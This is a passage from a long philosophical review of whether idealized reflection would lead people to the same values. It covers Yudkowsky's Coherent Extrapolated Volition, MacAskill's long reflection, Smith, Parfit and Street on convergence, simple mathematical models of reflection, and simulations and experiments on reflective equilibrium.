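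In his reply, Christiano conceded that the guide loses much of its value once people have fixed their most obvious problems, and that even the simplest step can favour one of a person's conflicting desires over another. Carlsmith agreed that it was reasonable to defer to someone who had improved in this way. Years earlier, Christiano (2012) had tried to specify a goal for an AI precisely in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. He claimed only that his proposal would not obviously have terrible consequences, and did not think it solved the problem of controlling AI.

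Another response is to accept that reflection has no single outcome. Carlsmith doubts that many of his possible idealized selves would devote themselves to eating bricks or maximizing helium. If none of the remotely plausible ones would torture cats, then torturing cats is a mistake for him, even if these selves disagree about much else. This seems right and may be enough for many practical purposes. But it doesn't help the altruist decide about the novel, because plausible versions of her end up on both sides. It also requires a prior idea of which versions are plausible, since brainwashing could produce a version of Carlsmith who tortured cats.

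Carlsmith himself thinks that some choices create values rather than discover them. He borrows a distinction between passive and active ethics from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Suppose a woman believes that she should do whatever she would do with full information, and then she acquires it. Under her theory, she should now do whatever she would do in exactly her situation. She can't find out what that is without deciding, and the theory offers no basis for the decision, so at some point she has to choose for herself.

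On this view, idealized selves are advisers with no final authority. A friend of Carlsmith's worried that his idealized self might resemble the Harry Potter villain Voldemort. Carlsmith thinks the friend is free to reject that self, even if every good process of reflection would lead to it. Carlsmith likes to imagine consulting a ghost who can go anywhere and has endless time and patience, but who isn't much cleverer than he is. He trusts this ghost more than galaxy Joe, partly because he understands what the ghost is.

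He admits that he hasn't worked out how such a choice differs from an arbitrary one, beyond noting that the person making it need not feel indifferent. Appealing to choice is an honest response to the failure of the alternatives, but it is awkward as a test of value change. If choosing can make values a person's own, the converted Elsa can make the cult's values her own by choosing them. To say that her choice doesn't count, we would need a further condition on who is choosing and how they came to be that way.

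### Extrapolating everyone at once

When a group reflects, someone must also decide how to combine its members' conclusions. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) addresses this problem while asking what goal programmers should give an AI powerful enough to reshape the world. Yudkowsky trusted nobody, including himself, to write down the correct moral principles, so he wanted the AI to work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. The last condition would also require the AI to predict how people influence each other.

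For example, Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, but the real reason is that Fred hates him. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified at what he had wanted. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's extrapolated volition, meaning what the improved Fred would want, doesn't include killing Steve.

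Yudkowsky expected some of these predictions to be poor guides, and he named three possible problems. *Spread* is how unpredictable the person's wishes would be. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. Galaxy Joe's favourite world, for example, would be very hard to explain to the present Joe.

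When people disagree, the strength and clarity of their preferences matter as well as the number of people who hold them, so a weak, muddled preference shared by 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 per cent. Yudkowsky hoped that enemies' hatreds would cancel out, while the wishes of people like Gandhi, who loved everyone, would add up. He also wanted preventing something to require less agreement than bringing it about. If there were an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves would prize cheesecake for reasons we can't comprehend, the AI should not fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop them destroying existing cheesecakes. If humanity's wishes don't cohere, the AI must not force them to. It should fail visibly and safely, since humanity may not want anything in the relevant sense.

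This gives a sensible answer to galaxy Joe, whose warnings deserve more weight than his positive instructions. But Yudkowsky had doubts about the rules within two days of writing them. He worried that requiring compromise would make a bad starting procedure too hard to replace, and he moved most of the rules to a list of features that a pleasant society might adopt later. He kept the idea of an initial procedure meant mainly to find out which procedure people would prefer.

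That revives the problem of circularity, which Yudkowsky handled much as Christiano later did in his reply. You can ask what definition of wisdom you would choose if you knew more and thought faster, and then let that version of you choose the next definition. You can't start by asking what you would choose if you were wiser, because "wiser" isn't defined yet. Yudkowsky accepted that different starting procedures might lead to different endpoints, each best by its own standard. He didn't much mind, as long as people ended up in "a Nice Place to Live". But that condition needs a standard too, and the endpoints can't provide it if each is best by its own.

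Yudkowsky also conceded that 80 per cent of humanity might be selfish and vote to exclude the other 20 per cent. He refused to prevent this by building rights into the initial procedure, because he thought that would amount to programmers taking over the world. A possible safeguard was a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But Yudkowsky saw that a judge from the past might veto moral progress, since many Americans of 1800, including most abolitionists, would have recoiled from the interracial marriages of 2000.

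### The long reflection

Other philosophers would leave the reflecting to actual people. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects interviews in which William MacAskill proposes that humanity first reduce the risk of extinction almost to zero. It would then spend perhaps ten thousand years working out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible, such as settling other star systems. He points out that Aristotle defended slavery despite thinking hard about ethics, and that we are probably making equally serious mistakes. Ten thousand years is short compared with the billions of years humanity might last, like the few minutes a person might spend thinking before choosing a career.

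MacAskill would begin with improvements that seem good on almost any view, such as more intelligence, knowledge, empathy and time, rather than have people commit to one moral method at the start. He hopes people would then converge. If they didn't, they could compromise by devoting different parts of the universe to different values.

This is less neutral than it sounds. As with an individual, more empathy will probably favour some values over others. The rules of the debate also affect the outcome. *The long reflection as the great stagnation* notes that one version of the proposal would count migration from one society to another as some evidence that the second is better, but would not count higher fertility or faster economic growth as evidence of moral superiority. That may be the right choice, but people would have to make it before the reflection began.

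The economist Robin Hanson thinks the pause itself would bias the result. His *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (2021) responds to *The Precipice* (2020), in which Toby Ord places the long reflection between reaching safety and fulfilling humanity's potential. Ord guesses that a bare minimum of binding international rules would be enough for safety. Hanson replies that preventing irreversible change would take far more control than preventing nuclear war, because many small, connected choices add up within a few decades to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. Preventing all such changes for centuries would require what could fairly be called a world government.

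Living under such a government would also change people's values, including their attitudes to change. They would get used to a static world devoted to discussion, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending the pause required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going indefinitely. A society that reflected for millennia and concluded that reflecting was the best way to live would approve of its own process, just as the novel's readers approve of theirs.

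*Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (Stocker, 2020) adds that people might have to settle some of the biggest questions before the reflection could even start. They might need a global government to remove the risk of nuclear war, enhanced minds to do the thinking, and longer lives so that those who made the sacrifices would see the outcome. Aristotle defended slavery in a society that depended on it, and the philosophers of the long reflection might likewise defend whatever made their own position possible.

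In *Robin Hanson on the long reflection*, an online discussion of Hanson's post, one defender suggests blocking only changes that nobody could reverse even in principle, and otherwise letting society develop. Another participant replies that reversibility depends on effort, and that with enough of it people might be able to undo almost anything short of extinction. Others argue that the alternatives are worse, since without a pause AI might destroy the world or economic pressures might distort human values. Hanson's objection also applies to a world that doesn't pause, because competition and new technology will change how people judge the future too, and nobody will have chosen those influences for their wisdom.

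*For A Deep Reflection* makes a more modest defence, arguing only that humanity should wait for better decision-makers before making decisions of cosmic significance. This needn't involve freezing society for ten thousand years. But someone has to judge which decision-makers are better, and until those decision-makers arrive, the people judging will be using their current values.

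## Whether reflection would lead people to the same values

MacAskill hopes that people who reflected for long enough would converge, meaning that different starting points or different orders of reflection would end in the same values. This hope runs together three claims:

- One person would reach the same values by any route, whatever she happened to read or experience first.
- Different people would reach the same values as each other.
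- The values they reached would be correct.

Each claim can be true while the next is false. An egoist and an altruist might both be so settled that no sequence of books or experiences would change them. Each would always end up with the same values, but the egoist's would differ from the altruist's. If the novel that turns its readers into egoists worked on everyone, whatever else they had read, all of humanity would share one set of values. But that agreement would result from the novel's power and would be no evidence that egoism was correct.

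The meaning of "correct" depends on the theory. Realists hold that correct values match facts about value that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. Idealizing subjectivists hold that the correct values for a person are, by definition, whatever that person's idealized self would value, so two people could disagree forever and both be right.

### Smith on why reasons require agreement

Michael Smith expected fully rational people to want the same things, and he thought a great deal depended on it. According to *Converging on values* (Hubin, 1999), Smith was trying to reconcile the objectivity of moral statements with their power to motivate, given that motivation comes from people's desires. His solution relied on normative reasons, considerations that justify an action, as opposed to the motives that produce it. These reasons depend on what a person would want if she were fully rational. For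 Smith, being fully rational includes having all relevant true beliefs and no false ones, imagining the options properly and not being depressed or apathetic. It does not include reaching any particular conclusion, since agreement would be trivial if people counted as irrational simply for dissenting.

Smith claimed that there are normative reasons only if all fully rational agents would converge in their desires. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, finds two arguments for this. The first is that people who argue about whether there is a reason to do something seem to be talking about the same thing. If reasons varied with each person's rational desires, "there is a reason" would mean a reason *for me* when I said it and a reason *for you* when you denied it, so we might not be disagreeing. The second is that without convergence, my reasons would depend on the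 desires I happened to start with, which Smith thought too arbitrary to justify an action.

Even the most rational people will presumably still like different drinks. Smith reconciles this with shared values by treating such preferences as part of a person's circumstances. He prefers beer to wine, but he agrees that if he preferred wine, he would have a reason to visit a bar that sold good wine. A beer drinker and a wine drinker can therefore both want anyone in either situation to have the drink that person likes.

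Sobel admires this move but points out that it works only for tastes. He borrows a distinction from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it in any situation in which he likes it. Gibbard also opposes cruelty, but he wants not to be cruel even in situations in which he would enjoy it. His opposition to cruelty is an ideal, as is anything else a person wants to hold to even if her desires change. Some people treat dressing fashionably as an ideal in this sense, although they don't think others are immoral or irrational for dressing badly. Full convergence would require far more than moral agreement, because all rational agents would have to agree about which preferences are tastes and share all their ideals, including personal ones like this.

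Sobel also rejects both arguments for the claim that reasons require convergence. If two people dispute whether Anna has a reason to leave her job, they are both talking about what *Anna* would want after deliberating well. One of them can be wrong about that, just as someone can be wrong about how red wine affects her body. Sobel's liking for chocolate ice cream is arbitrary, but it still seems a good reason for him to order chocolate. On Smith's view, if rational people failed to converge, nobody would have a reason even to avoid pain. Sobel finds this hard to take seriously, and it is hard to disagree with him.

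### What history shows

Smith also saw reasons to expect convergence. Moral argument tends to produce agreement, and he thought the best explanation was that people are converging on moral truths that are far from obvious but can be reached by reasoning. Argument helped end some past disputes that had looked as deadlocked as today's.

Sobel replies that agreement can have many causes. Many of the moral arguments that won people over contained factual and logical mistakes. Their audiences were often in a poor position to object, or already shared the speaker's upbringing and moral vocabulary. Much of the persuasion also relied on religious authority, which fully informed people might not accept. To support his prediction, Smith would need a string of cases in which radically different cultures came to agree because of facts and logic. Agreement among the humans who happen to be left is not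 enough, "as if we could make ourselves right by killing dissenters", so he would also need grounds for extending the pattern to all possible rational agents.

The causes Sobel lists would produce agreement on false views as easily as on true ones. This greatly weakens the historical evidence for convergence, though rational people might still converge.

### How Parfit discounts dissenters

Derek Parfit made a more modest prediction in *On What Matters* (2011). He believed that people can recognize some truths about reasons by intuition, such as that the nature of agony gives us a reason to want to avoid it. If well-informed and careful people kept disagreeing about such truths, it would be hard to believe that any of them had this ability. He therefore predicted broad agreement about reasons and morality among people who had all the other relevant facts, meant the same things by words like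 "ought", thought carefully about the arguments and were free of distorting influences. In the wording of *Nietzsche’s Mountain* (2017), "nearly all" of us would agree.

Much ordinary disagreement is compatible with the view that reflection would lead people to the same values. *(outline for presentation, Nov. 5)* (2013), a set of reading notes on Parfit's chapter, lists the causes of disagreement that he thought were either removable by reflection or not very important. People disagree about the facts, mean different things by "ought", and treat wrongness as all or nothing when it comes in degrees. Some questions are about borderline cases or have no precise answer.

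The condition about distorting influences is harder to assess. If "distorted" just meant "led to the wrong answer", the prediction would be trivially true. According to the notes, it has to refer to a fault in how someone reasons. We should therefore be able to spot the fault without looking at the conclusion. Self-serving bias meets this requirement reasonably well. But Parfit also counted people's commitment to their own beliefs as a distortion. A possible objection in the notes is that this begs the question against religious believers, whose commitment may be part of having a faith.

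Parfit's discussion of Friedrich Nietzsche shows how much disagreement can be excluded by requiring people to reflect in ideal conditions. Parfit thought people already largely agreed that suffering is in itself bad for the sufferer, but Nietzsche seems to deny it. Parfit suggested that Nietzsche reasoned badly because he was under pressure to come to terms with his own suffering. If so, his disagreement would not count, because he was not reflecting in ideal conditions.

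In *Attitudes to suffering*, Janaway argues that Nietzsche's disagreement is real and has a plausible basis. Nietzsche thought that a good life involves personal growth, and that some of this growth is possible only through suffering. Janaway cites Kay Redfield Jamison, a professor of psychiatry, who wrote that she would probably choose to have her bipolar disorder because it had made her feel things more deeply. Parfit could reply that the suffering is still bad and only its effects are good. But in Janaway's reading, Nietzsche thought that suffering has no fixed value, and that we can have reason to want it when growth gives it a meaning.

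Nietzsche, too, suspected that his opponents' judgment was distorted, and that they wanted to abolish suffering because they were timid and overvalued comfort. So each side can explain away the other's view as the product of a psychological need. Nietzsche could add that his illness had taught him something about suffering that healthy philosophers didn't know. We might settle this by finding out which needs make people reason badly, but not by assuming that anyone who denies that suffering is bad must have distorted judgment.

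Parfit's condition that everyone use the same concepts excludes still more people. Janaway quotes the philosopher Mark Schroeder's complaint that several of Parfit's best-known opponents turn out not to disagree with him, because they supposedly lack the concept of a reason or of morality. Each exclusion may be defensible, but together they make Parfit's prediction very hard to test.

### Caligula and the man who ignores Tuesdays

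The critics' most famous examples of people whose values would not converge are imaginary. Gibbard described an ideally coherent Caligula, a Roman emperor who wants above all to make other people suffer. He has his facts right and his desires don't conflict, so more reflection will not change him. If such a person is possible, Smith's prediction about *all* rational agents is false. Parfit's prediction is safer because it concerns what actual people would think. Idealizing subjectivism still implies that Caligula has reason to torture people. The rest of us have reason to stop him, but on this theory we can't say that he is mistaken about his own reasons.

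Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he does not care at all what happens to him on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference was plainly irrational, and that theories basing reasons on desires could not explain why.

Sharon Street, a leading defender of the view that value depends on our attitudes, sided with the man in her 2009 article "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference". She called people like him and Caligula ideally coherent eccentrics and argued that if we imagine them carefully enough, we will stop thinking that they must be making a mistake. In her view, what matters to a person depends on the values they start from, and it is an accident that ours are more familiar.

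Her defence depends on what the man is like when Tuesday arrives. In one version, his preferences change at midnight and he bitterly regrets having scheduled the operation. His idealized self would then judge differently on a Monday and on a Tuesday, so he doesn't converge even with himself. In another version, he is just as indifferent on the day itself. This man is easier to defend, but he is less of a problem for Parfit, who held that pain is bad because it involves having a sensation one dislikes. On that account, if the man doesn't dislike the sensation on Tuesdays, he isn't suffering.

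*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a post on the philosopher Richard Chappell's blog, argues for a third interpretation. One could imagine, for instance, a man whose agony on Tuesdays hurts as much as anyone else's, but who sincerely considers it unimportant, whatever day it is. Many people will feel that he is missing something. A realist can say that he is missing a reason, while Street can say that his values are coherent but very unlike ours. The example does not show which of them is right, but it suggests that coherence and full information would not be enough to make everyone agree.

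### Values that evolution selected

Actual humans are much more like each other than like Caligula, which makes agreement among them more likely. Natural selection favoured ancestors who looked after their children, returned favours and avoided injury, and it presumably shaped our basic values accordingly. But this explanation for our similarity also casts doubt on what we would agree about. Charles Darwin remarked that if humans had grown up under the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers.

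Street's "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" (2006) argues against realism from the influence of natural selection on our values. If selection had nothing to do with the independent truth about value, our values could be correct only by an extraordinary coincidence. Otherwise, the realist must explain how selection led our ancestors towards that truth. The obvious explanation is that recognizing the truth about value helped them to survive, but Street thinks this is poor science, because wanting to feed one's children helps them to survive whether or not feeding them is good.

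Careful reflection does not obviously correct for evolution's influence on people's values, because people judge some values by relying on other values that evolution also influenced. Even if people reached a perfect reflective equilibrium, they might only have made the values that selection gave them more consistent.

David Enoch replies on behalf of realists. Suppose that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection pushed our ancestors towards values that promote survival, so it also pushed them towards values that are at least roughly correct, even though none of them was detecting the truth about value. Critics object that Enoch assumes a value judgment when the reliability of such judgments is in question. A realist can answer that nobody can check all of their faculties without using any of them, and that even testing our eyesight involves looking.

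This reply shows that a realist can consistently trust some of her values, but it is less reassuring because creatures with other values could say the same. Bees capable of philosophy, for example, could start from the assumption that the hive is good and conclude that evolution had guided them well. Other realists, such as Peter Singer, point to values that selection seems unlikely to have favoured, including equal concern for distant strangers, and suggest that we reached them by reasoning. If so, reflection can take people beyond the values evolution gave them, though it could still lead different people to different values.

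### Why Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt convergence

By 2025 MacAskill had become doubtful about widespread agreement. That year he and Fin Moorhouse wrote *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They ask whether most people with power would come to hold the correct view of what makes the future good and act on it. They count only people who would change course if they learned that something else was better, which excludes someone who helps the poor and would carry on even if she learned that another cause was better.

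They think today's agreement is only weak evidence that reflection would lead people to the same values. Nearly everyone values health and wealth, but mostly because these are useful for whatever else they want. Some agreement also comes from outside pressure. In 1890 the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy after the US government had pressed the Church to abandon it, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. People have also done very little moral reflection so far. Two people who set off from the same spot in different directions will still be close after ten metres but may be far apart after a hundred miles, and people's values could likewise diverge with more reflection.

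They also don't think that past moral progress settles the matter. Modern people naturally approve of the changes that produced modern values. Even if the progress is real, its causes may not operate in future. Groups that suffered discrimination protested and organised on their own behalf, but the roughly 200 million chickens people slaughter every day can't do that.

Very capable AI advisers could correct factual mistakes and bad reasoning, but people may choose advisers who share their outlook, as politicians do, or ignore the advice they get. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone who is buying their partner a birthday present and suspects that, after countless years of reflection, they would no longer think their partner's interests special. Most people would buy the present anyway.

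Greater wealth might lead people to spend more on good causes, because they run out of things to buy for themselves sooner than they run out of causes to fund. The evidence so far is discouraging. Billionaires own around $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that return. People who care about the distant future may also save more and have more children, so their values might spread, but those values could include a bad ideology.

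If moral realism is true, people have something to converge on, and the two authors think agreement is more likely. But the correct moral view would probably seem strange, even alien, to most people. Some philosophers hold that believing an act is wrong necessarily motivates a person, at least somewhat, to avoid it. If so, people may prefer not to find out what morality requires. Otherwise, they may find out and not act on it, just as many of us think we should give to charity but don't.

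If realism is false, people have less reason to resist the conclusions they reach on reflection, but they also have less reason to reach the same ones. Two people might both become classical utilitarians, who want the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, and still disagree about which experiences are best and how to produce them. They might also use different methods of reflection, and someone who doubts objective values exist has little reason to believe that one method is objectively correct.

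Even if people would converge in good conditions, several things could prevent those conditions from arising. Humanity could die out. Competition could produce a future that nobody chose. False beliefs about non-moral matters could spread because they are catchy. Or people could make the most important decisions early, leaving later generations stuck with them.

This pessimism depends on a demanding standard of agreement, which comes from the authors' earlier argument that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. They also use this standard to argue against the popular idea that humans would converge with each other but not with aliens or AI systems. They think shared human preferences are too vague to lead everyone to such a narrow range, so they find it more plausible either that almost nobody converges or that very different beings do. If the range is wider,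 rough human agreement could be enough.

### Trading instead of agreeing

People who never agree may still be able to bargain, and Moorhouse and MacAskill consider this a more likely route to a very good future than agreement. Suppose most people want a pleasant, familiar kind of world, and a minority wants as much well-being in the universe as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way, and the minority could have all the other galaxies that humans can reach. Each side would get nearly everything it wanted. Two groups that want the same resources can sometimes combine their aims. For example, people who value bliss and people who value wisdom could create a society whose members are both blissful and wise.

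Trade needs at least some people, perhaps a small minority, to hold the correct view and act on it. It also works badly when each side wants unlimited resources for a very specific purpose. Similar values don't guarantee a deal either. If Annie and Bob both care about worship but worship different gods, each may find it easier to trade with an environmentalist than with the other.

Bargaining also allows extortion. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless someone who does care hands over his resources. Whether or not the victim gives in, he may think the world is worse than if the person threatening him had never existed. If bad outcomes weigh more heavily than good ones, carrying out even a small share of such threats could destroy most of the value of the future. Trade could also fail because a few people hold all the power, or because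 a majority bans what a minority most values.

Still, the authors end up less pessimistic than they began. MacAskill had once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 per cent of what it could be, and he now puts it at 5 to 10 per cent. They also reject the conclusion that each of us should grab power in case nobody else comes to share our values. If nobody converges, one person can gain very little by seeking power, whereas if many different beings would converge, an individual could do more good by helping the world survive and go well.

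Bargaining is a promising way for people with different values to live together. But it starts from the values each party already has, so it offers no way to tell whether the cult corrupted Elsa's values. A group that can instill values in people could even send its converts to bargain.

### What agreement would be evidence of

If people did reflect and reach the same values, realists would take this as a sign that people had found the truth. How good a sign it was would depend on why they agreed. They might agree because they all share a bias that evolution gave them. Or they might have come across the kind of idea Moorhouse and MacAskill describe, which people are likely to adopt merely by considering it and which then makes them less likely to change their minds again.

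Agreement would be better evidence if it came from beings with very different histories who had reflected separately and by different methods. Aliens would be ideal, while AI systems that had learned from human writing would be less useful because they might have picked up human biases. Agreement between humans and aliens would make a purely human bias an unlikely explanation, but both might still find the same false idea irresistible.

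Even complete agreement about which acts are right would not settle what makes them right. Parfit argued that the best versions of several rival moral theories give the same verdicts. Baumann, in *Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination*, compares this to the possibility that rival scientific theories fit exactly the same evidence but explain it in incompatible ways. In the philosophy of science, that possibility usually serves as an argument against realism, and Baumann suggests reading Parfit's result in a similar way.

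If Elsa before the cult and Elsa after it would reach the same values on reflection, an idealizing subjectivist would not have to choose between them. He can value their agreement for that reason, without treating it as evidence of an independent truth. But he still has to say which processes count as reflection, because a sufficiently thorough cult would also bring both Elsas to the same values.

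## Models and measurements of convergence

Whether people who reflect end up agreeing depends on how each round of reflection changes the differences between them, which simple arithmetic shows could shrink or grow. Suppose a woman cares only about her own happiness and other people's, and let w be the weight she gives to other people's, from 0 if she ignores it to 1 if she cares about nothing else. Each round of reflection changes her weight from w to f(w), where the rule f is the same in every round.

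One possible rule is f(w) = 0.5w + 0.3. Someone who starts at 0.6 stays there, because 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.6. Everyone else halves their distance from 0.6 in each round. Another possible rule is f(w) = 3w² − 2w³. Someone who starts at 0, 0.5 or 1 stays there, but 0.5 is unstable, because anyone who starts slightly below it moves towards 0 and anyone who starts slightly above it moves towards 1.

| Rounds of reflection | 0.5w + 0.3, from 0.1 | 0.5w + 0.3, from 0.9 | 3w² − 2w³, from 0.45 | 3w² − 2w³, from 0.55 |
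|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| 6 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 8 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The near-egoist and the near-saint in the first pair end up agreeing, while the two moderates in the second pair become opposites. Both rules are illustrations, and nobody has shown that anyone's reflection follows either of them.

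### When differences shrink

The first rule satisfies the contraction condition and the second does not. A rule is a contraction if there is some number k below 1 such that, for any two starting weights x and y,

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ k × |x − y|

Each round shrinks the gap between any two people to at most k times its previous size. After n rounds, the gap is at most kⁿ times its original size, so it approaches zero. The mathematician Stefan Banach proved that a contraction of this kind has exactly one resting point and that every starting point leads toward it. For the first rule, k is 0.5, so ten rounds reduce a gap of 0.8 to less than 0.001.

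Under the second rule, a gap of 0.1 between people at 0.45 and 0.55 grows to about 0.15 in a single round. The slope of the rule, 6w(1 − w), is approximately the factor by which a small difference is multiplied each round. It is above 1 for weights between roughly 0.21 and 0.79, so in that range reflection drives similar people apart. Contraction guarantees agreement but isn't necessary for it, because a rule could push two people apart for a while and still bring them to the same weight later.

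The guarantee also requires everyone to follow the same rule. If one person follows 0.5w + 0.3 and another follows 0.5w + 0.1, both rules are contractions, but the first person always ends at 0.6 and the second at 0.2.

The forum comment *A couple of quick points about “reflective equilibrium”* (2013) suggests that a person's moral judgments might never settle, but keep changing as she revisits arguments she has already considered. A simple rule with this result is f(w) = 1 − w, which moves someone from 0.3 to 0.7 and back forever.

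### When the order matters

The comment also raises the possibility of path dependence, in which a person's final values depend on the order in which she meets the arguments. To model this, we need a separate rule for each experience. Suppose that reading the novel that makes its readers egoists halves the weight w a person gives to others, so g(w) = 0.5w, and that a month of volunteering moves her halfway towards caring only about others, so h(w) = 0.5w + 0.5.

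If she starts at 0.4 and reads the novel first, she drops to 0.2 and then rises to 0.6. If she volunteers first, she rises to 0.7 and then drops to 0.35. She has the same two experiences either way. The order makes no difference only if g(h(w)) = h(g(w)) for every w, in which case mathematicians say the two rules commute.

Both of these rules are contractions, so if two people with different starting points have the same experiences in the same order, their values will draw together. But the order still matters. If someone repeatedly reads the novel and then volunteers, the weight at the end of each cycle will approach 2/3. If she volunteers first and then reads the novel, it will approach 1/3. A person who counted every argument she had ever heard equally would avoid this problem, though it isn't obvious that she should.

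### Simulations of reflective equilibrium

Philosophers have built more detailed models of how people reach reflective equilibrium. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, represent a topic as a small set of sentences, together with their negations and the logical connections between them. The simulated person begins with commitments, the sentences she accepts, and looks for a theory to account for them. The computer scores each combination of theory and commitments on three things:

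- **Account:** how closely the commitments match what the theory implies.
- **Systematicity:** how much the theory implies with how few principles.
- **Faithfulness:** how many of the original commitments survive.

The overall score is a weighted average of the three. The computer picks the best theory for the current commitments, then the best commitments for that theory, and repeats this until neither changes. This process always stops, because the score never falls and the number of combinations is finite.

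Their main example has two rival principles and five particular judgments, A to E. The first principle implies A, B and C and rules out D. The second implies C, D and E and rules out B. Someone who starts out accepting all five judgments can't keep them all under either principle. In one run, she adopts the second principle and keeps A as an extra principle. She then drops A because the theory is simpler without it, and ends up accepting C, D and E, rejecting B and having no opinion on A. But at the first step, the first principle with E as the extra would have scored equally well, and the computer breaks ties at random. So the same person, starting from the same judgments, could have ended up with the first principle instead.

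Beisbart and colleagues also ran the example from 500 random sets of starting commitments. In 95 per cent of the runs, the process found a combination of theory and commitments that no other combination outscored, and in 75 per cent of those the theory matched the commitments exactly. So the method usually does well by its own scoring, but that doesn't show whether different people would reach the same theory and commitments.

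A larger set of simulations used the same model on 13,000 random topics, each with seven sentences and two random sets of starting commitments. About half of the 26,000 runs reached a full equilibrium, an unbeatable combination in which theory and commitments match exactly. Of those runs, 77 per cent could reach only one such equilibrium, so a person's starting point usually settled her result. Two people agreed much less often. Of the 2,444 pairs in which each person had exactly one full equilibrium, only 648 (27 per cent) reached the same one.

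The pairs did better on compatibility, a weaker test than complete agreement. Two people's views are compatible if they can be combined without contradiction. The share of compatible pairs rose from 7 per cent at the start to 31 per cent at the end, though reflection also made 17 per cent of the initially compatible pairs incompatible.

The computer also tried every possible set of starting commitments on 30 of these topics. In a typical case, about 870 starting points led to a full equilibrium, but they led to only 22 different equilibria, so reflection narrowed the options a great deal. Even so, for every sentence in every topic, some equilibria included the sentence and others included its negation. People with different starting commitments could therefore use the method and reach opposite answers about whether a particular act was wrong.

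Most of the increase in agreement probably came from the preference for systematic theories, which rules out many theories people could otherwise adopt. More pairs ended up compatible when systematicity had more weight in the simulations, and fewer did when it had less. This makes the result less encouraging for anyone who shares Carlsmith's doubts about favouring simple theories in ethics.

### One case at a time

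The simulated people in that model can see the whole topic at once. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) models people who consider one case at a time, as philosophers do with thought experiments. A case is a string of yes-or-no features, such as YYYN. A principle consists of a central case and a tolerance, which is the maximum number of features by which another case can differ and still fall under the principle. Some cases come with an intuition that the person should accept or reject them.

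When an intuition conflicts with her principle, she can change the central case, change the tolerance, suppress the intuition or postpone the decision. Suppose her central case is YYYN, she tolerates one difference, and she has an intuition in favour of NYYY, which differs in two places. She can bring NYYY under her principle by moving the central case to NYYN or to YYYY. Both changes are minimal, but the two resulting principles cover five cases each and have only two in common, so her choice will affect how she treats many later cases.

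Baumgaertner and Lassiter designed the process so that every individual would reach an equilibrium, then counted how many different equilibria a group of ten reached. When the ten started with different principles, they reached close to ten equilibria. When they all started with the same principle, they still tended to drift apart, especially if they had more intuitions, because each conflict was another chance to choose differently. They did well at reaching a single shared equilibrium only when they also had the same habits for resolving conflicts, agreed on which features mattered most, had equally many intuitions and met the cases in the same order, and even then they didn't always reach one.

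This counts against the idea that careful use of the method is enough to produce agreement, but the model probably exaggerates the problem. Simulated people can never reconsider a case once they have accepted or rejected it, so early decisions influence them more than they would influence someone who could. Two nearly identical principles also count as different equilibria. And the ten never talk to each other, though Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that talking would help considerably. They mention courts, where earlier rulings constrain later ones, but precedent makes judges agree whether or not the first ruling was a good one.

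### Philosophers and the order of cases

Experiments on real people confirm that the order of cases matters. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman showed professional philosophers and two comparison groups moral scenarios in different orders. Some scenarios concerned the doctrine of double effect, which says that it can be worse to harm someone as a means to an end than as a side effect. Others concerned the difference between acting and failing to act, or whether luck affects how much blame someone deserves. The order changed the philosophers' judgments about as much as it changed the comparison groups'. It also substantially influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

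The effect on principles is more worrying. If someone's verdict on a case shifts, she might hope her principles will correct it. But if the shift has already shaped her principles, adjusting verdict and principles until they fit could make the shift permanent.

To test whether philosophers had simply answered too quickly, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, made some participants wait and encouraged them to think about different versions of the scenario and different ways of describing it. This reduced neither order effects nor framing effects, in which people respond differently to the same outcomes depending on the description, for instance as lives saved or lives lost. Philosophers who reported expertise on these issues, or who said they already had a stable opinion, were no less susceptible.

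The experiments enforced only a short pause, which is far less than a thousand years of thought, and they used difficult scenarios on which people may have only weak views. Nobody has shown that presenting cases in a different order would lead a philosopher to favour torturing cats. Still, the experiments undermine the assumption that training and care are enough to remove path dependence.

### Asking the same question again

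People also give different answers when they see the same case twice. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people to choose which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including the number of dependent children, the years of life a transplant would add, past drinking and time on the waiting list. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. Each session contained 60 choices. Six cases appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features rearranged so that people would not recognize them.

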